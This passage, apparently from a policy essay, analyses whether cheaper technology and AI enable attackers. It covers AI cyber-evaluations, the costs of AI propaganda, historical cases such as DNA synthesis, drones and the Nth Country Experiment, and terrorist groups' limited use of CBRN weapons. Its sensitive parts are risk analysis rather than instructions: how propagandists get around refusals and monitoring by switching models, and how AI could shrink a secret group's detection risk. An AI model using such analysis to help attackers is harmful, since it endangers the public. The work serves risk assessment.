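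They published these success rates and a heat map of potential savings, but no numerical score. Estimating savings from a success rate takes judgement. A model that solves a problem 30 per cent of the time might save an expert nearly a third of the work, or none if checking its failures takes as long as doing the job.

The success rates soon went out of date. In November 2025, Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro had solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, up from 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. It had at least ten tries at each challenge and needed to succeed only once, so its results aren't strictly comparable with those of Gemini 2.0 Flash, but the improvement was clearly large. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of Google's 13 new challenges, each of which simulated a whole attack.

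This kind of gap is expected when an attack has several stages, because the success rates multiply. A model that passes each of five stages 60 per cent of the time will complete all five only 8 per cent of the time, but at 90 per cent per stage that rises to 59 per cent. Success at whole attacks can therefore arrive quite suddenly, so a score of zero in late 2025 was weak evidence about the models of 2026.

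The cost estimates are the least reliable part of the framework. Everyone who made them worked for the same company, and Rodriguez and colleagues describe such estimates as subjective. A single espionage operation, the SolarWinds hack of 2020, raised the average cost of the final stage from $16,500 to $525,000. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which sets out how the company decides whether a model is too risky to release, still warns that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

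The choice of baseline is a more basic problem. The estimates describe what an attack would cost a professional at Google, so they assume that an attacker can buy skill at a daily rate. An amateur may be unable to afford the same skill. AI that supplied it might make the attack possible for the amateur, but this would appear in the estimates only as a few days' salary saved. The framework is therefore better at measuring savings for people who could already carry out an attack than at identifying who has newly become able to.

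Records of real attacks could help fill this gap, but they are seldom detailed enough. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) found that most reports of AI-assisted attacks describe the damage but not the procedure, which makes it hard to tell what AI contributed. At the time, it found large-scale use of AI in attacks on people, such as fraud and impersonation, but only research papers or scattered real cases for most stages of attacks on computer systems.

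### Propaganda, where labour dominates the cost

Online propaganda requires hardly any materials, but it used to require a lot of people. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* reports that around the 2016 US election, a team of 400 at Russia's Internet Research Agency produced almost 1,000 items a week at its peak. *Puppets or partners?* (2026) lists salaries, infrastructure and oversight as the main costs of such "troll farms", whose staff run fake accounts.

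Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, modelled how AI would change the cost of writing the posts. Without AI, a post costs w/L, where w is the writer's hourly wage and L is the number of posts they write in an hour. With AI, the same person checks a model's drafts and throws away the bad ones. This is cheaper if

(w/(α·L) + IC) / p < w/L

Here α is how many times faster a person can check a draft than write a post, IC is the computing cost of a draft, and p is the share of drafts that are usable.

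Suppose a propagandist pays a writer $6 an hour to produce 15 posts an hour, or 40 cents a post. If the writer checks AI drafts instead, and checking is five times faster than writing, each draft costs 8 cents in labour and perhaps 1 cent in computing. If three in four drafts are usable, a usable post costs 12 cents, a saving of 70 per cent. If only one in four is usable, it costs 36 cents, a saving of 10 per cent. Cheaper computing would hardly help, because labour accounts for 8 of the 9 cents spent on each draft.

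Musser took wages and output mostly from news reports about Russian operations, and the speed of checking drafts from studies of programmers. Across 10,000 random combinations of these inputs, AI began to save money when about 25 per cent of drafts were usable, with a 95 per cent range from 12 to 51 per cent. If 75 per cent were usable, a campaign of ten million posts would save about $3 million, roughly two-thirds of its writing costs, with a range from $430,000 to $9.4 million.

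These are estimates from 2023, when Musser thought most campaigns would still want a person to check each post. The checker accounts for most of the remaining cost. By Musser's figures, a post costs about 44 cents if a person writes it and 1 cent if a model writes it unsupervised. *Tailored Truths* (2025) found a similar gap. In its experiments, an AI system debated with people for about 15 minutes for less than half a cent. That made it 28 to 147 times as cost-effective as human labour at the rates news reports gave for scams and state influence campaigns. By August 2025, *AI Propaganda factories with language models* had concluded that fully automated production was within reach, even for individuals with ordinary computers.

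Writing is only part of a campaign's cost, though. Musser assumes that a propagandist writes between 5 and 25 posts an hour, but the Internet Research Agency's 400 people produced only 1,000 items a week, or two or three each. The two figures probably cover different kinds of work, but the difference still suggests that the agency was paying for much more than writing. Musser notes that maintaining a large network of fake accounts often costs more than producing the content. If writing were 30 per cent of a campaign's budget, a 70 per cent saving on it would reduce the total by only 21 per cent.

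Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda* (a separate work from the study of Taiwan and India), examined DC Weekly, a Russian influence operation's website that posed as an American news outlet. Until September 2023, the site mostly copied articles from elsewhere with small edits. Its operators then began using OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite articles, and the site published about 2.4 times as many a day as in its busier months before the change. In a survey experiment with 880 Americans, the AI-assisted articles were about as persuasive as the earlier ones, and readers found the site equally credible.

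The case supports the prediction that AI increases output, but it cannot confirm Musser's savings. Nobody outside the operation knows what the site cost to run, and Wack and colleagues could not rule out other changes at the same time. The site had also been copying and pasting, which was already very cheap. AI may have helped more by letting the operators take stories from a wider range of sources and slant them as they wanted than by saving hours of writing.

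AI developers can try to push the cost back up by training models to refuse, which lowers p, or by watching for misuse and closing accounts. Musser found that the value of monitoring depends heavily on what else propagandists could use. If they could otherwise only write by hand, good enough monitoring would cancel the whole $3 million saving. If they could switch to a slightly worse open-weight model, which anyone can download and run outside the developer's control, monitoring would cost them at most about $740,000.

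Refusals have the same weakness. A propagandist who is free to choose the model can use the least resistant one, so the average across models matters little. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models by asking them to write posts based on claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-backed sources. The most resistant model avoided spreading the claim in 91 per cent of its responses, and the least resistant in only 9 per cent.

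As text gets cheaper, more of the difficulty lies in getting people to read and believe it. *Puppets or partners?* describes campaigns in which AI writes thousands of distinct messages and volunteers post them from their own accounts, because people trust their friends more than they trust strangers. Such a campaign spends less on writers but has to recruit and organise the volunteers. Large operations are also still expensive. Quelle and colleagues cite leaked documents suggesting that Russia's digital influence work has an annual budget of hundreds of millions of dollars. That budget is compatible with AI having reduced costs, since a government may order more posts when each one is cheaper.

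## What happened when earlier technologies became cheap

Robin Hanson complained that warnings about small groups becoming ever more dangerous came without data showing the trend. Several older technologies have good figures for either cost or attacks, but not both. Their outcomes also differ. The cost of sequencing a human genome fell by a factor of about 190,000 in two decades with no visible effect on terrorism, while armed groups were killing people with hobby drones within a few years of the drones reaching shops.

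### DNA sequencing and synthesis

DNA sequencing means reading the order of the bases, the chemical units that make up a strand of DNA. The US National Human Genome Research Institute estimates that sequencing a human genome would have cost about $50 million in 2003. The cost was about $14 million by 2006 and under $1,500 by late 2015. DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs*, a copy of the institute's longer series, shows the cost falling from about $95 million in September 2001 to about $500 in 2022, halving every 14 months on average.

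These are the costs of large centres that sequence DNA all day. NHGRI counts staff, supplies and a share of the machines, but leaves out quality control and most of the data analysis. In *DNA Synthesis and Sequencing Costs and Productivity for 2025*, the biotechnology analyst Carlson (2025) describes one recent machine that can sequence more than 30,000 human genomes a year. Someone who bought it to sequence one genome would pay far more than $500. They could send a sample to a company instead, but the company would then know about it.

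Gene synthesis matters more than sequencing to people worried about weapons, because it makes DNA to order, while sequencing only reads it. Carlson (2022) began collecting prices in 2000, and the resulting charts became known as Carlson curves. Synthetic genes cost $4 per base in 2003 and 2 cents in 2017, a 200-fold fall. Carlson got many of the figures by phoning people, and warns that price and cost differ in this business. Companies have often sold synthetic DNA for less than it cost to make, and many went bankrupt. Their investors therefore paid for part of the fall, and prices could rise again.

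Lawful customers responded strongly to the lower price. According to Carlson, demand for synthetic DNA grew about as fast as the price fell, so the industry's revenue hardly changed in ten years. Attackers did not respond nearly as strongly. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites a count of 42 bioterrorism incidents from 1972 to 2014, or about one a year. Only one of them, the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States, was deadly, and it killed five people. A separate count of 24 biological crimes between 1990 and 2015 included one death.

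Incidents averaged one a year. The number could have grown over time, but not in proportion to the fall in price. Gene synthesis became about 27 times cheaper between 2003 and 2014. If incidents had risen from one a year to 27 over the same period, 2014 alone would have accounted for more than half of the 42 recorded in four decades. A doubling could easily go unnoticed, especially since public records may miss most attempts. The counts also end in 2014 and 2015, so a later effect remains possible.

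The most likely explanation is that the bottleneck was laboratory skill, as Righetti's estimates suggest, not the price of DNA. Suppliers also screen orders, and few groups have seriously wanted biological weapons.

### The Nth Country Experiment

In the 1960s the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory, a nuclear weapons laboratory in California, ran what would now be called an uplift study. US analysts had been trying to guess the "4th country" to test a nuclear bomb, and after France did so in 1960, they began to worry about the "Nth". The laboratory wanted to find out whether "a few capable physicists, unfamiliar with nuclear weapons" could design one from public information alone (National Museum of Nuclear Science and History, *Nth Country Experiment*, 2019).

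The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that gets government documents declassified, has published the surviving records. In 1964 the laboratory gave the task to David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently finished their doctorates. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. They could read anything in the open literature and ask for unclassified computing and technical help. They had to communicate with the supervising committee in writing, in case its members revealed something through "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions".

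The design took three person-years of work. Dobson and Selden learned only after their final briefing at the laboratory that the weapon would probably have worked, with an explosion on the scale of Hiroshima. The experiment's conclusion was that a government with limited resources could design a credible weapon.

The experiment gave good evidence of what strong physicists could do with a library, but it had no comparison group, so it showed little about how much the library helped. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the report, doubted that just any three physicists would have succeeded, since these were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. The participants also knew that a bomb was possible, unlike the scientists who built the first one.

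A paper design was also the cheap part of the project. According to estimates in the experiment's report, plants to produce the fissile material, which releases a bomb's energy, would cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, and would employ several hundred people. Assuming a generous $50,000 a year for a physicist in the 1960s, the design would have cost $150,000, or about 0.2 per cent of the cost of building the plants and running them for a year. Getting the design for free would have left the total almost the same.

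Tacit knowledge was another obstacle. The report apparently had enough detail for a machine shop to work from, but nobody tried to build the device. Frank said that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that most technical people would think it much harder to pass on understanding. He contrasted this with a common belief after the war that the secret of the bomb would fit on a few pieces of paper.

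In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. Today nine states have nuclear weapons, and a tenth, South Africa, built some and dismantled them. The number has stayed low partly because the weapons are difficult to build and partly because some capable states have chosen not to build them. Germany and Japan have had the money and the physicists for decades, but they rely on American protection and have signed the treaty against acquiring such weapons. For states that do want a bomb, the National Security Archive still considers access to fissile material the most significant barrier.

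### Dynamite and mass-produced rifles

In *Power to the People*, the security scholar Cronin (2020) draws a more worrying lesson from history: "Never have so many possessed the means to be so lethal." The book contrasts "closed" innovation, which armed forces do themselves, with "open" innovation, in which commercial products spread to ordinary people. Most military innovation in the twentieth century was closed. Cronin argues that robotics, synthetic biology and AI are now open, continuing an old pattern that includes dynamite and the AK-47.

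Alfred Nobel patented dynamite in 1867, and it became essential to mining and construction. It also became a weapon of choice for the first modern terrorists, according to the Pell Center's *Audrey Kurth Cronin* (2019). A little over a decade after the patent, in 1880, Russian revolutionaries set off dynamite in the Tsar's Winter Palace. Irish republicans began a bombing campaign in Britain the following year.

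Nearly all dynamite continued to be used for breaking rock. Quarries and railway builders used it in bulk, so its price can't have stopped most people from attacking a palace. A bomber still needed a cause, usually some accomplices, and a willingness to risk being hanged. Governments also responded, as when Britain made it a serious crime in 1883 to possess explosives in suspicious circumstances.

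The AK-47, which the Soviet army adopted in 1949, began as a closed technology. It reached guerrillas in large numbers in the 1960s and 1970s, mainly because the Soviet Union, China and their allies gave rifles away and helped other countries make them. It also spread because recruits could learn to use it quickly. Many guerrillas paid nothing for their rifles because governments chose to bear the cost, and a movement without a friendly government could find rifles much harder to get.

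### Small commercial drones

Military drones can cost millions of dollars each. allAfrica's *Is Africa Becoming a New Arena for Adaptive Drone Warfare?* (2026) gives a retail price of under $4,910 for a Chinese hobby drone that Ukraine uses in its war with Russia. The hobby drone does only part of a military drone's job, so comparing their prices does not give a true cost curve. But even that partial capability was a great improvement for a group that could never have bought a military drone.

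Ready-to-fly camera drones became popular around 2013. According to the Combating Terrorism Center at the US Military Academy, Islamic State first killed with a drone in October 2016, and its drone campaign peaked the following spring before declining along with the group. Vision of Humanity's *How drones have shaped the nature of conflict* reports that the number of non-state groups carrying out at least one drone attack rose from six in 2018 to 91 in 2023, while the number of states using drones rose only from 16 to 40. Small rebel groups in Myanmar needed little formal training to use drones and relied largely on online instructions.

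ACLED, which records political violence, counted 469 non-state groups that had used drones in attacks in the previous five years (*What's driving conflict today?*, 2025). Of these, 58 first did so in 2025 and 411 did so earlier. Few groups were using drones in 2018, so most of the 411 probably started between 2021 and 2024, perhaps 100 a year. On these figures, new groups were taking up drones more slowly by 2025, although ACLED describes the growth as exponential.

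The number of drone strikes kept rising, from 364 in 2018 to over 42,000 in 2025, according to the Institute for Economics and Peace's *Global Peace Index 2026 Report* (2026). The war between Russia and Ukraine accounts for about four in five of the strikes recorded since 2018, so most of this increase has little to do with newly capable groups.

Based on Vision of Humanity's figures, drone strikes became about 12 times as common between 2018 and 2023, while deaths rose less than threefold, to just over 3,000. The average number of deaths per strike therefore fell from about 2.7 to 0.6. This is partly because strikes in Ukraine, which made up 30 per cent of the total in 2023, kill fewer people than strikes elsewhere. Cheaper drones may also do less damage each. Multiplying the number of strikes in 2023 by the 2018 deaths per strike would give more than four times the actual number of deaths.

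Price is also a poor guide to when armed groups adopt drones. African groups began using commercial drones later than those in the Middle East (Daily Maverick, 2025), although the same products were on sale. The Guardian's *Drones reshape war in Colombia as deaths and injuries mount* (2026) cites ACLED's count of one drone attack in Colombia in 2023, 38 in 2024 and 149 in 2025. The defence ministry counted none, 61 and 333 in the same years. Colombia's larger armed groups earn a great deal from cocaine and could have afforded hobby drones years earlier. They may have been waiting for somebody else to show that drones worked, and Daily Maverick describes the war in Ukraine as a source of inspiration and technology for groups in Africa and beyond.

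Drone attacks also remain geographically concentrated. *How Often Overlooked Non-State Actors Are Using Drones* (Horsey, Ellis and colleagues, October 2025) places more than 90 per cent of drone attacks by non-state groups in the Middle East and North Africa. The groups ACLED records using drones are insurgents, militias, gangs and cartels, and most had members, money and enemies before they had drones. Millions of people in peaceful countries own camera drones, and very few have used them to attack anyone.

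### Rented cybercrime services

Some criminals who can attack computers sell attacks as a service to people who can't, so the buyers don't need to learn how.

In April 2018 European police closed Webstresser, a site that knocked other websites offline for a fee by overloading them with traffic. Europol, the European Union's police agency, said that prices started at €15 a month and that the site had more than 136,000 registered users and had carried out four million attacks. Many of those users had probably never bought an attack, but few, if any, of the other cases made so many people capable of one so quickly.

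Most of these attacks did limited damage, because the target usually comes back online when the traffic stops. Rented ransomware can do more harm. Ransomware locks a victim's files until they pay, and some developers let other criminals use theirs in return for a share of the ransom. In May 2021, an attack with software from one such group, DarkSide, led the operator of the largest fuel pipeline in the United States to shut it down for several days. People who use these services still have to get into a victim's network, collect the money and avoid arrest.

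Police can also shut down a rented service for all of its customers at once, whereas nobody could have recalled the AK-47s already in circulation. Closing Webstresser cut off all of its customers, though they could look for another seller.

### Comparing the cases

| Technology | Fall in cost | Who took it up for harm | Lag | What held others back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing and synthesis | 190,000-fold for reading (2001–2022), 200-fold for writing (2003–2017) | Very few; about one bioterrorism incident a year by any method | No matching rise by 2014 | Laboratory skill, screening, lack of interest |
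| Nuclear weapon design | From a vast secret programme to three person-years | Ten states built weapons | Four years to the second state, about 60 to the tenth | Fissile material, tacit knowledge, alliances and treaties |
| Dynamite | Unclear, but cheap enough for quarries | Revolutionaries and nationalists | About 13 years | Motive, accomplices, new laws |
| AK-47 | To nothing, for groups with a state sponsor | Guerrillas | One to two decades | Lack of a sponsor |
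| Small drones | From millions of dollars to under $5,000, for part of the job | 469 non-state groups in five years | About three years for Islamic State, ten in Colombia | Organisation, lack of an example to copy |
| Rented cyberattacks | From years of training to €15 a month | Customers of one site with 136,000 registered users | None, since sellers designed them for misuse | Fear of arrest, the steps a service leaves out |

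A possible explanation for this pattern is that harmful use spreads fastest when a product is ready to use, is sold for ordinary purposes and needs no rare material. Drones and dynamite meet or nearly meet all three conditions and spread quickly, whereas nuclear weapons meet none and have hardly spread.

The other cases fit less well. Armies bought the AK-47 for war, and Webstresser's customers had few innocent uses for it, yet both products reached many people. Being sold for ordinary purposes seems to be only one of several ways a product can spread widely. Synthetic DNA is sold for ordinary purposes and costs pennies, but turning it into a weapon takes rare skill, and hardly anyone has done it. Of the three conditions, working out of the box fits the cases best.

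Even this condition explains little about when groups start using a technology, since hobby drones worked out of the box for years before Colombian groups used them. It also concerns the number of people who use a product rather than the harm each one does. An attack by any of Webstresser's customers was trivial compared with what a single nuclear state could do.

AI could fit either pattern. A person who gets a plan from a chatbot is in much the same position as Dobson and Selden, with a design but the expensive work still to do. But someone whose AI agent carries out a whole cyberattack is closer to a customer of Webstresser.

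Six cases are too few to establish a rule, and the way people choose cases makes this worse. Hammes (2020) observes in *Terror and Technology From Dynamite to Drones*, a review of Cronin's book, that analysts who are asked about terrorists and modern technology often point to high-profile events. This leaves out cheap products that nobody misused. Suppose that 200 technologies became cheap, that attackers took up ten of them, and that all ten met the three conditions. Anyone who studied only those ten would find no exceptions to the rule. But if 100 of the harmless technologies also met the conditions, only about 9 per cent of the technologies that met them would have become weapons.

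The table includes DNA synthesis because people feared it and nuclear weapons because governments feared them. Choosing technologies this way introduces its own bias, because governments restrict frightening technologies, and those restrictions may be why the harm did not follow. A fairer test would start from a list of everything that became much cheaper in a given period, regardless of what happened next, and most of that list would be ordinary products such as photocopiers and microwave ovens.

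## Why terrorist groups have rarely used the most destructive means

Terrorists mostly use guns and bombs. The Global Terrorism Database, which the START research consortium at the University of Maryland compiles from public reports, lists 181,691 attacks from 1970 to 2017. The main weapon was an explosive in 51 per cent of them and a firearm in 32 per cent. Chemical weapons account for 321 attacks, biological weapons for 35 and radioactive material for 14, together about one attack in 500. None involved a nuclear weapon. The pattern seems to have lasted. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a 2026 brief by the terrorism scholar Daniel Byman and the computer scientist V. S. Subrahmanian, attributes over 80 per cent of attacks in the last decade to guns and several types of bomb.

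Terrorist groups may be unable to use more destructive weapons, may not want to, may get caught before they can, or may find simple weapons good enough. These explanations lead to different expectations about AI. If groups lack the ability, AI could change this by making the weapons easier to build and use, but that would make no difference to groups that do not want them. If groups are usually caught first, AI would help them only if it made their preparations harder to detect. If simple weapons are good enough, groups would switch only if AI made the more destructive ones a better option.

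| Explanation | What cheaper capability would do if it is right |
|---|---|
| Groups cannot do it | Lead to more attacks, if the thing that gets cheaper is the thing they lack |
| They do not want to | Very little, except among the few groups that do want to |
| The authorities catch them first | Lead to more attacks if projects become smaller and quicker, unless AI helps the authorities more |
| Simple weapons are good enough | Nothing until the alternative beats a bomb on cost and reliability, then possibly a lot |

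Each explanation could be right about some groups and wrong about others. All four predict that unconventional attacks will be rare, so counting attacks can't show which is correct.

The counts are also much better evidence about ordinary terrorism than about catastrophes. If some kind of attack has not happened in 50 years, its yearly probability could be as high as 6 per cent, because at that rate about one in 20 such periods would pass without an attack. Righetti put the yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic at 0.15 per cent today and 1.05 per cent in the AI scenario. The chance of 50 years without such an epidemic is 93 per cent at the lower figure and 59 per cent at the higher one, so the historical record is little help in telling the two risks apart, even though one is seven times the other.

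The record counts against the most confident warnings. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) reports that several senior public figures and political scientists predicted a mass-casualty attack with unconventional weapons within five or ten years. By 2019, about 25 years had passed since the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo was active, without a catastrophe on the scale they feared. Even if the predictions meant only a 50 per cent chance of such an attack every ten years, the chance of 25 years without one would have been about 18 per cent.

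### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo is the best-documented example of a group that wanted highly destructive weapons and mostly failed to make them. The cult killed 13 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, but its years of work on biological weapons apparently never hurt anyone. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), a study done with the help of former insiders, examines how the cult developed its weapons. *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, by Bleek, who worked on the early stages of that study, draws on its first edition and describes the biological programme as the most extensive yet found outside a state.

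Aum began as a yoga studio in the 1980s. By 1995 it had roughly 10,000 members in Japan, about two dozen properties, and offices in the United States, Germany and Russia. It was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons, and its followers included science graduates from leading universities. The head of the biological programme had studied virology at doctoral level, and another senior member was a doctor.

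This was less expertise than it sounds. The programme's head had not trained as a microbiologist and had no practical feel for working with bacteria. When the study came out, Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, said that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", whereas a properly trained person making chemical weapons can follow a recipe (CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011)). This fits Aum's record, since its chemists killed people and its biologists did not.

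Poor management added to the cult's difficulties. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, seems to have restarted the biological programme in 1992 on a whim. Members were also interested in plasma guns, earthquake machines and giant mirrors in space, and the cult bought land in Australia where it hoped to find uranium. Bleek describes a group with a short attention span and little patience for technical difficulties. The biological team began mass production without evidence that what it was making was dangerous.

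Aum lost time and skill by trying to keep its weapons work secret. In 1990 police arrested three of its leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The police did not know about the weapons, but Aum expected a raid, dismantled its facilities, and did not return to biological weapons in earnest until 1992. It also lost practical knowledge when it moved work from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for security reasons. Police investigation hindered Aum less than these precautions did. After neighbours complained about a foul smell from one building, police collected samples but did not have them tested until after the subway attack.

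Bleek thinks bungling contributed as much to Aum's failure as the difficulty of the task did, so a more competent group might do better. But he also finds that if Aum had solved any one of its problems, several others would probably have remained. Every stage of such a project must succeed, so by the earlier arithmetic an attacker gains little from AI that helps with only one stage and more from AI that helps a little with all of them. AI that can diagnose mistakes would be most useful to a group like Aum, which kept trying after repeated failures.

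### Skill in state weapons programmes

Governments have also struggled to develop biological weapons, although they had far more money than terrorist groups and could hire legally. In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that the main obstacles are intangible, such as how a programme organises its work and passes on knowledge, and that secrecy makes them worse. She interviewed people who had worked in the American and Soviet programmes.

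The Hear This Idea interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons* describes a Soviet facility that recruited leading specialists from a nearby university in the 1970s. They took about five years to learn weapons work, even though experienced weapons scientists trained them. American scientists, who had no such teachers, told Ben Ouagrham-Gormley that they needed about two decades before they felt they knew enough.

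Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that terrorist groups have rarely used the most destructive means because they lack tacit knowledge, which people in a laboratory usually learn by working side by side for months. She describes a Belgian researcher who spent about a year in New York learning one routine laboratory technique but could not reproduce it back in Belgium, perhaps because the water was different. In another case, Western physicists suspected that Soviet colleagues had made up their unusually good measurements of sapphire. After the Cold War, a Russian visitor to Britain demonstrated the method, which involved hanging the crystal from a thread greased with oil from behind the experimenter's ears. The British needed about a year to get the same results.

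Buying equipment does not provide the knowledge needed to use it. Iraq and Libya both bought machines for enriching uranium but left them in their crates because nobody knew how to use them. Experts can also underestimate how much of their own knowledge the work requires. When Ben Ouagrham-Gormley asked a former Soviet weapons scientist whether terrorists could make a biological weapon, he said it would be easy. She then asked him to go through the whole process, and he kept thinking of more things the terrorists would have to know until he changed his mind.

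Secret programmes also tend to put loyal people in charge instead of competent ones. Iraq replaced qualified scientists with people the regime trusted, and a dentist ran one of South Africa's facilities. Managers divide the work so that no one knows too much, so a scientist with a problem may never meet the colleague who has solved it.

The argument has weaknesses. In a review of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book-length version of it (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016, *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*), the political scientist Jacques Hymans complained that the book never defines success. An army wants weapons that it can store, aim and use near its own soldiers. A programme can fail by that standard and still be extremely dangerous. Hymans gives the example of a 1979 accident at a Soviet facility, which might have killed tens of thousands if the wind had been blowing towards the town. He also notes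 that South Africa's programme achieved its main purpose of supplying weapons for assassinations. The history therefore shows that reliable military weapons are hard to make, but it is weaker evidence that a group willing to settle for something cruder would fail.

### Control and secrecy

Shapiro's *The terrorist's dilemma* uses terrorists' own documents to study how groups manage their members. Leaders generally want violence that serves a political purpose, but the people who carry it out may prefer other targets, misjudge what would help the cause or waste the money. An ordinary manager would ask for reports and receipts, and would dismiss anyone who ignored instructions. In a secret organisation, reports could be used as evidence, conversations could be overheard, and a dismissed member would know enough to put the leaders in prison.

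Leaders therefore have to trade off secrecy against control. According to Social Science Space's *Book Review* (2015), Shapiro thinks the public should find this reassuring, because the problems secrecy creates normally stop groups from working effectively. He treats al-Qaeda, which carried out the attacks of 11 September 2001, as an exception. It had a safe base in Afghanistan at the time and could plan more freely than terrorists can now.

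A secret project is more likely to be discovered if it involves more people or takes longer. Suppose each member has an independent 5 per cent chance per year of getting caught or talking to the police. Ten people who need three years have a 21 per cent chance of finishing undetected, while three people who need one year have an 86 per cent chance. If AI did the work of seven of the ten and saved two years, the group would be four times as likely to finish undetected, even if AI did not improve the weapon.

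This is probably the most important way in which AI could change Shapiro's conclusion. A group doesn't have to persuade a language model to take part or argue with it about targets. But a model can replace only the members who provide knowledge or write. The group would still need people to buy supplies, rent buildings and carry out the attack, and they are the most likely to attract attention, so replacing the others might reduce the risk of detection by less than the drop in membership suggests.

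### Who wants such weapons

Asal, Ackerman and Rethemeyer (2012), in *Connections Can Be Toxic*, analysed statistically which terrorist organisations pursue chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Groups with allies, and groups based in authoritarian countries with fairly strong connections to the global economy, were more likely to do so. Asal and colleagues found no significant link with religious ideology, although earlier case studies had suggested that religion was a factor. START's *New study shows alliances and not religious ideology are key to forecasting* adds that larger groups were more likely to pursue such weapons and that inexperienced groups were less likely to use them or try to.

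Later work partly supports this. START's *New study examines factors contributing to CBRN pursuit* finds that the groups most likely to seek these weapons have many allies, kill many people and operate in wealthy countries, but that these factors did not necessarily make a group better able to get the weapons. *Breaking taboos* covers 140 insurgent groups from 1998 to 2012 and finds that few sought such weapons. Groups that attacked cultural sites were more likely to seek them, which suggests that groups willing to break one taboo are more likely to break another.

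These findings suggest that the groups that pursue these weapons are typically large and well connected, whereas small, isolated groups stand to gain most from AI. But pursuit depends on what seems achievable as well as on desire, and small groups may have ignored these weapons because they seemed out of reach. Alliances could be linked to pursuit because allies share skills and money, or because well-connected groups attract more journalists and so leave more evidence in the public sources that researchers use. These statistics are not enough to determine whether readily available help would lead more groups to pursue such weapons.

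Some evidence suggests that how easy a weapon seems to make affects whether groups want to pursue it. Ayman al-Zawahiri, then al-Qaeda's deputy leader, wrote that "the enemy drew our attention to" biological weapons by repeatedly worrying about how easy they were to make. Aum's failures, by contrast, led Asahara to suspect that American warnings were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

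Most groups also have reasons to avoid mass killing. They usually have political goals, and they do not want to kill or horrify their supporters. CSIS considers cults and nihilistic individuals more dangerous in this respect because they may want destruction for its own sake. A group may still want a terrifying weapon even if it has little desire to use it. NDU Press (2018) notes that having one could raise a group's status among its rivals.

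Education is a poor predictor of who will turn to violence, but it can help test whether terrorist groups lack technically trained people. In *Engineers of Jihad*, the social scientists Diego Gambetta and Steffen Hertog collected the biographies of violent Islamists and found that nearly half of those whose degree subject was known had studied engineering, a far higher share than among graduates in their countries. Left-wing militants included hardly any engineers. Gambetta and Hertog doubted that groups had recruited engineers for their skills, and suggested instead that disappointed career hopes and a liking for order and clear answers explained the pattern.

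Violent Islamist groups therefore had plenty of people who could handle technical material, yet they still mostly used guns and bombs. This is evidence against the explanation that they lacked educated recruits in general. They may still have lacked particular skills, since a civil engineer may know no more about microbiology than a lawyer does. It also suggests that AI could help movements that attract few technical graduates more than those that already have many.

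### When a bomb will do

Terrorists have practical reasons to prefer familiar weapons. Failure wastes scarce money and people, embarrasses the group and may lead the police to its other members. CSIS therefore describes terrorist groups as conservative about technology. They tend to adopt methods that others have shown to work. Even the attacks of 11 September combined two old methods, hijacking and suicide attacks. Philip Egert, another of the book's reviewers, asks why a group would spend years on a biological weapon that might not work when it could cause a disaster with ordinary explosives on a date it chose and post the video immediately.

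Cyberattacks offer a partial test, because simple ones like those Webstresser sold have been cheap to rent for years. US presidents have warned about cyberterrorism since at least 2009, but nobody has yet confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation. Cost can't have kept terrorists from renting the cheapest attacks. Taking a website offline for an afternoon probably frightens people too little to be worth the effort, and the attacks that would frighten them are still much harder to carry out.

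Such a group has to weigh a new weapon against the best one it already has. Suppose a conventional attack costs £10,000 and has a 60 per cent chance of success, while an unconventional one costs £1 million and has a 2 per cent chance. Each success then costs about £17,000 by conventional means and £50 million by unconventional means. If AI made the unconventional attack ten times cheaper and ten times more likely to work, each success would still cost £500,000. A group that only wanted publicity would have no reason to switch, but one that wanted to kill as many people as possible might accept the higher price.

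### Does technology favour governments?

Political scientist Thomas Hegghammer believes that technology has helped governments more than the people who fight them. In *Resistance is futile*, Hegghammer (2021) argues that the war on terror greatly increased the power of rich states. By 2014, for example, Western security services had learned how to stop Islamic State from establishing a base in Europe, so it had only scattered cells and sympathisers there. These carried out terrible attacks, but Hegghammer points out that no attacker struck more than once. Green (2021) quotes his conclusion that organised rebellion is now "virtually impossible in rich states", and finds parts of the argument convincing and, from a liberal point of view, disturbing.

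Hegghammer's argument is about organisations. It applies best to countries with strong security services, and much less to Myanmar or Colombia, where armed groups hold territory and have taken up drones. It also does not show that states can stop every individual. A government that can break up organisations has a good defence against destructive projects that need one. That defence would be much less useful if AI let one person do the work of a team, because the authorities would have to find someone who might never contact another extremist.

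Harmouch (2025), in *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism*, makes the strongest claim that the authorities stopped terrorists before they could use unconventional weapons. Al-Qaeda's leaders considered it a religious duty to acquire these weapons. They recruited scientists and set up laboratories in Afghanistan, which the American invasion shut in 2001. Harmouch says the group has never attacked the United States with such weapons because America and its allies worked relentlessly to stop it, not because it lacked the intent "or even technical capability".

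The last part of that claim is hard to accept as it stands. Harmouch also writes that al-Qaeda's main biological project had not produced a usable weapon by the time of the invasion, and compares its limitations with Aum's. One of the people who attest to the success of American intelligence is a former acting director of the CIA. The evidence better fits a combined explanation, that al-Qaeda lacked the skill in 2001 and the invasion took away the time and privacy it needed to develop that skill.

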